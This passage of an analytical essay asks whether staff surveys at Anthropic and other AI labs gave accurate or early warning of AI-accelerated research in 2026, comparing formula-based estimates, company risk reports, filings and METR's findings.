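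The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate labour acceleration from the pace of AI progress. An AI progress speedup of 1.7x requires research on algorithms to go twice as fast, which takes a labour acceleration of about 3.5x. On that reading, staff overstated their gain by a factor of more than three. This result is very uncertain, though. If AI caused 80% of the increase in every case, progress at 1.3 times the old pace would imply a labour acceleration of 1.7x, and progress at 3 times the old pace would imply 6.1x.

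Cotra reaches a much higher figure from the same assessment. She reasons as follows:

1. If AI alone doubles overall progress, it must speed up work on algorithms by more than that, perhaps 2 to 3 times, because training runs don't grow any faster.
2. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, the necessary labour acceleration may be about 10x.

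The third step accounts for most of the difference. Suppose that at the old pace ideas become 1.4 times as hard to find each year, and that hiring and new chips exactly offset this. At twice the pace, ideas become about twice as hard to find in a year (1.4²), while hiring and new chips still contribute a factor of 1.4. To sustain that pace, AI has to supply the remaining factor of 1.4. If research output rises with the square root of labour, labour acceleration has to nearly double over the year, for example from 5x to about 10x.

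Greenblatt's formula leaves this effect out because it describes progress at a single moment. Cotra's argument is sound if ideas are becoming harder to find at such a rate, but she has to guess how strong the effect is, and she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than 10x. The same assessment can therefore make 12x look three times too high or nearly right, so the calculation can't confirm the poll.

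### What companies reported during 2026

While staff were reporting 2x, 4x and 12x, their companies' leaders gave much lower figures, because the leaders were estimating the speed of the whole company. In February, Dario Amodei put the speedup at 15% to 20%. By Greenblatt's formula, that corresponds to a labour acceleration of about 1.5x or 1.6x, not far below the median of 2x that staff reported for Opus 4.6 the same month.

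In April, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview called the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. It also said, as reassurance, that any AI help so far had come from earlier models. Greenblatt thought this was backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research noticeably, a stronger one should speed it up more.

By August, Anthropic was using its models widely for research, and Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic's public risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but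 still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

| Month in 2026 | Source of the estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| February | Amodei | 1.15x–1.2x |
| April | Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card | Well below 2x |
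| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Significant, but below 2x |
| August | Anthropic's private risk report | Just below 2x, possibly above |
| September | Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card, as Mowshowitz reports | At least 1.5x |
| October | Google DeepMind, about its own progress | Not significant |
| November | METR, about Anthropic | About 2x, mostly because of AI |

Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, as Cotra reports. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, which applies if the company observes or expects a doubling. It said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current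 models. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

The rise from February to August is very steep. In Greenblatt's formula, going from 1.2x to nearly 2x requires labour acceleration to grow from 1.6x to about 5x in six months. Better models may have caused some of the rise, but some may come from the change of method, because Amodei was giving an offhand estimate while the risk report drew on internal indicators.

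According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring faster progress from AI's share of the code. The report may not reflect the company's settled view, however. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

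### Whether the surveys gave early warning

Staff surveys can be wrong about the size of a speedup and still give useful warning that one has begun. The best evidence for their usefulness comes from the period between April and November. Someone who believed the staff's 4x estimate in April and applied Greenblatt's formula would have put the AI progress speedup at 1.75x. Greenblatt doubted the 4x and, as Mowshowitz reports, expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. METR's figures for October imply about 1.7x. Accepting the staff's estimate in April would therefore have predicted the company's autumn speedup better than the sceptics' corrections did.

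That comparison somewhat overstates the survey's accuracy, because Anthropic had stronger models in October than in April. The 4x could have been far too high when staff reported it and become realistic only later. Even then, the estimate would have given six months' warning, which is more useful than a correct measurement that arrives late.

People inside the companies had been saying for some time that AI was speeding up their work, and Mowshowitz thinks outsiders who were surprised by METR's findings were wrong to discount these accounts.

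Staff also report gains when progress isn't speeding up. Anthropic's employees put their gain at 1.5x in August 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured, and the developers in METR's trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. So a reported gain is not in itself a warning of acceleration, though an unusually high one might be if someone decides in advance what counts as unusual. Anthropic once set such a threshold, 3x for Opus 4.5, and the Mythos Preview poll result was above it.

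The February survey is a worse precedent because its results suggested less progress when progress was apparently speeding up. The average gain was lower than in November, and in the end none of the 16 staff was counted as saying that the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Yet METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving faster since October. In its review of the February risk report, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The staff may well have been right that the model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, but the company had asked about replacement when the change was in how fast its existing staff worked.

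There was other early evidence besides the surveys. The steeper benchmark trend appeared in the same system card as the 4x figure, and the amount of code per person more than doubled between late 2025 and early 2026. Someone watching these records might have raised the alarm in April without surveying staff. But at that point, these records were no more precise than the survey. The benchmark trend depended heavily on where the break was, and the code counts couldn't show how much of the new code mattered. All three indicators pointed to a change, and together they made a better case for investigating than any one alone.

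This record covers one company during one acceleration, so it can't show how often such surveys raise false alarms. Google DeepMind would make a useful comparison. If its staff had also reported gains of 4x and 12x while its capabilities index rose at a steady rate, the Anthropic answers would look much less like a warning and more like what people say whenever they get a better tool.
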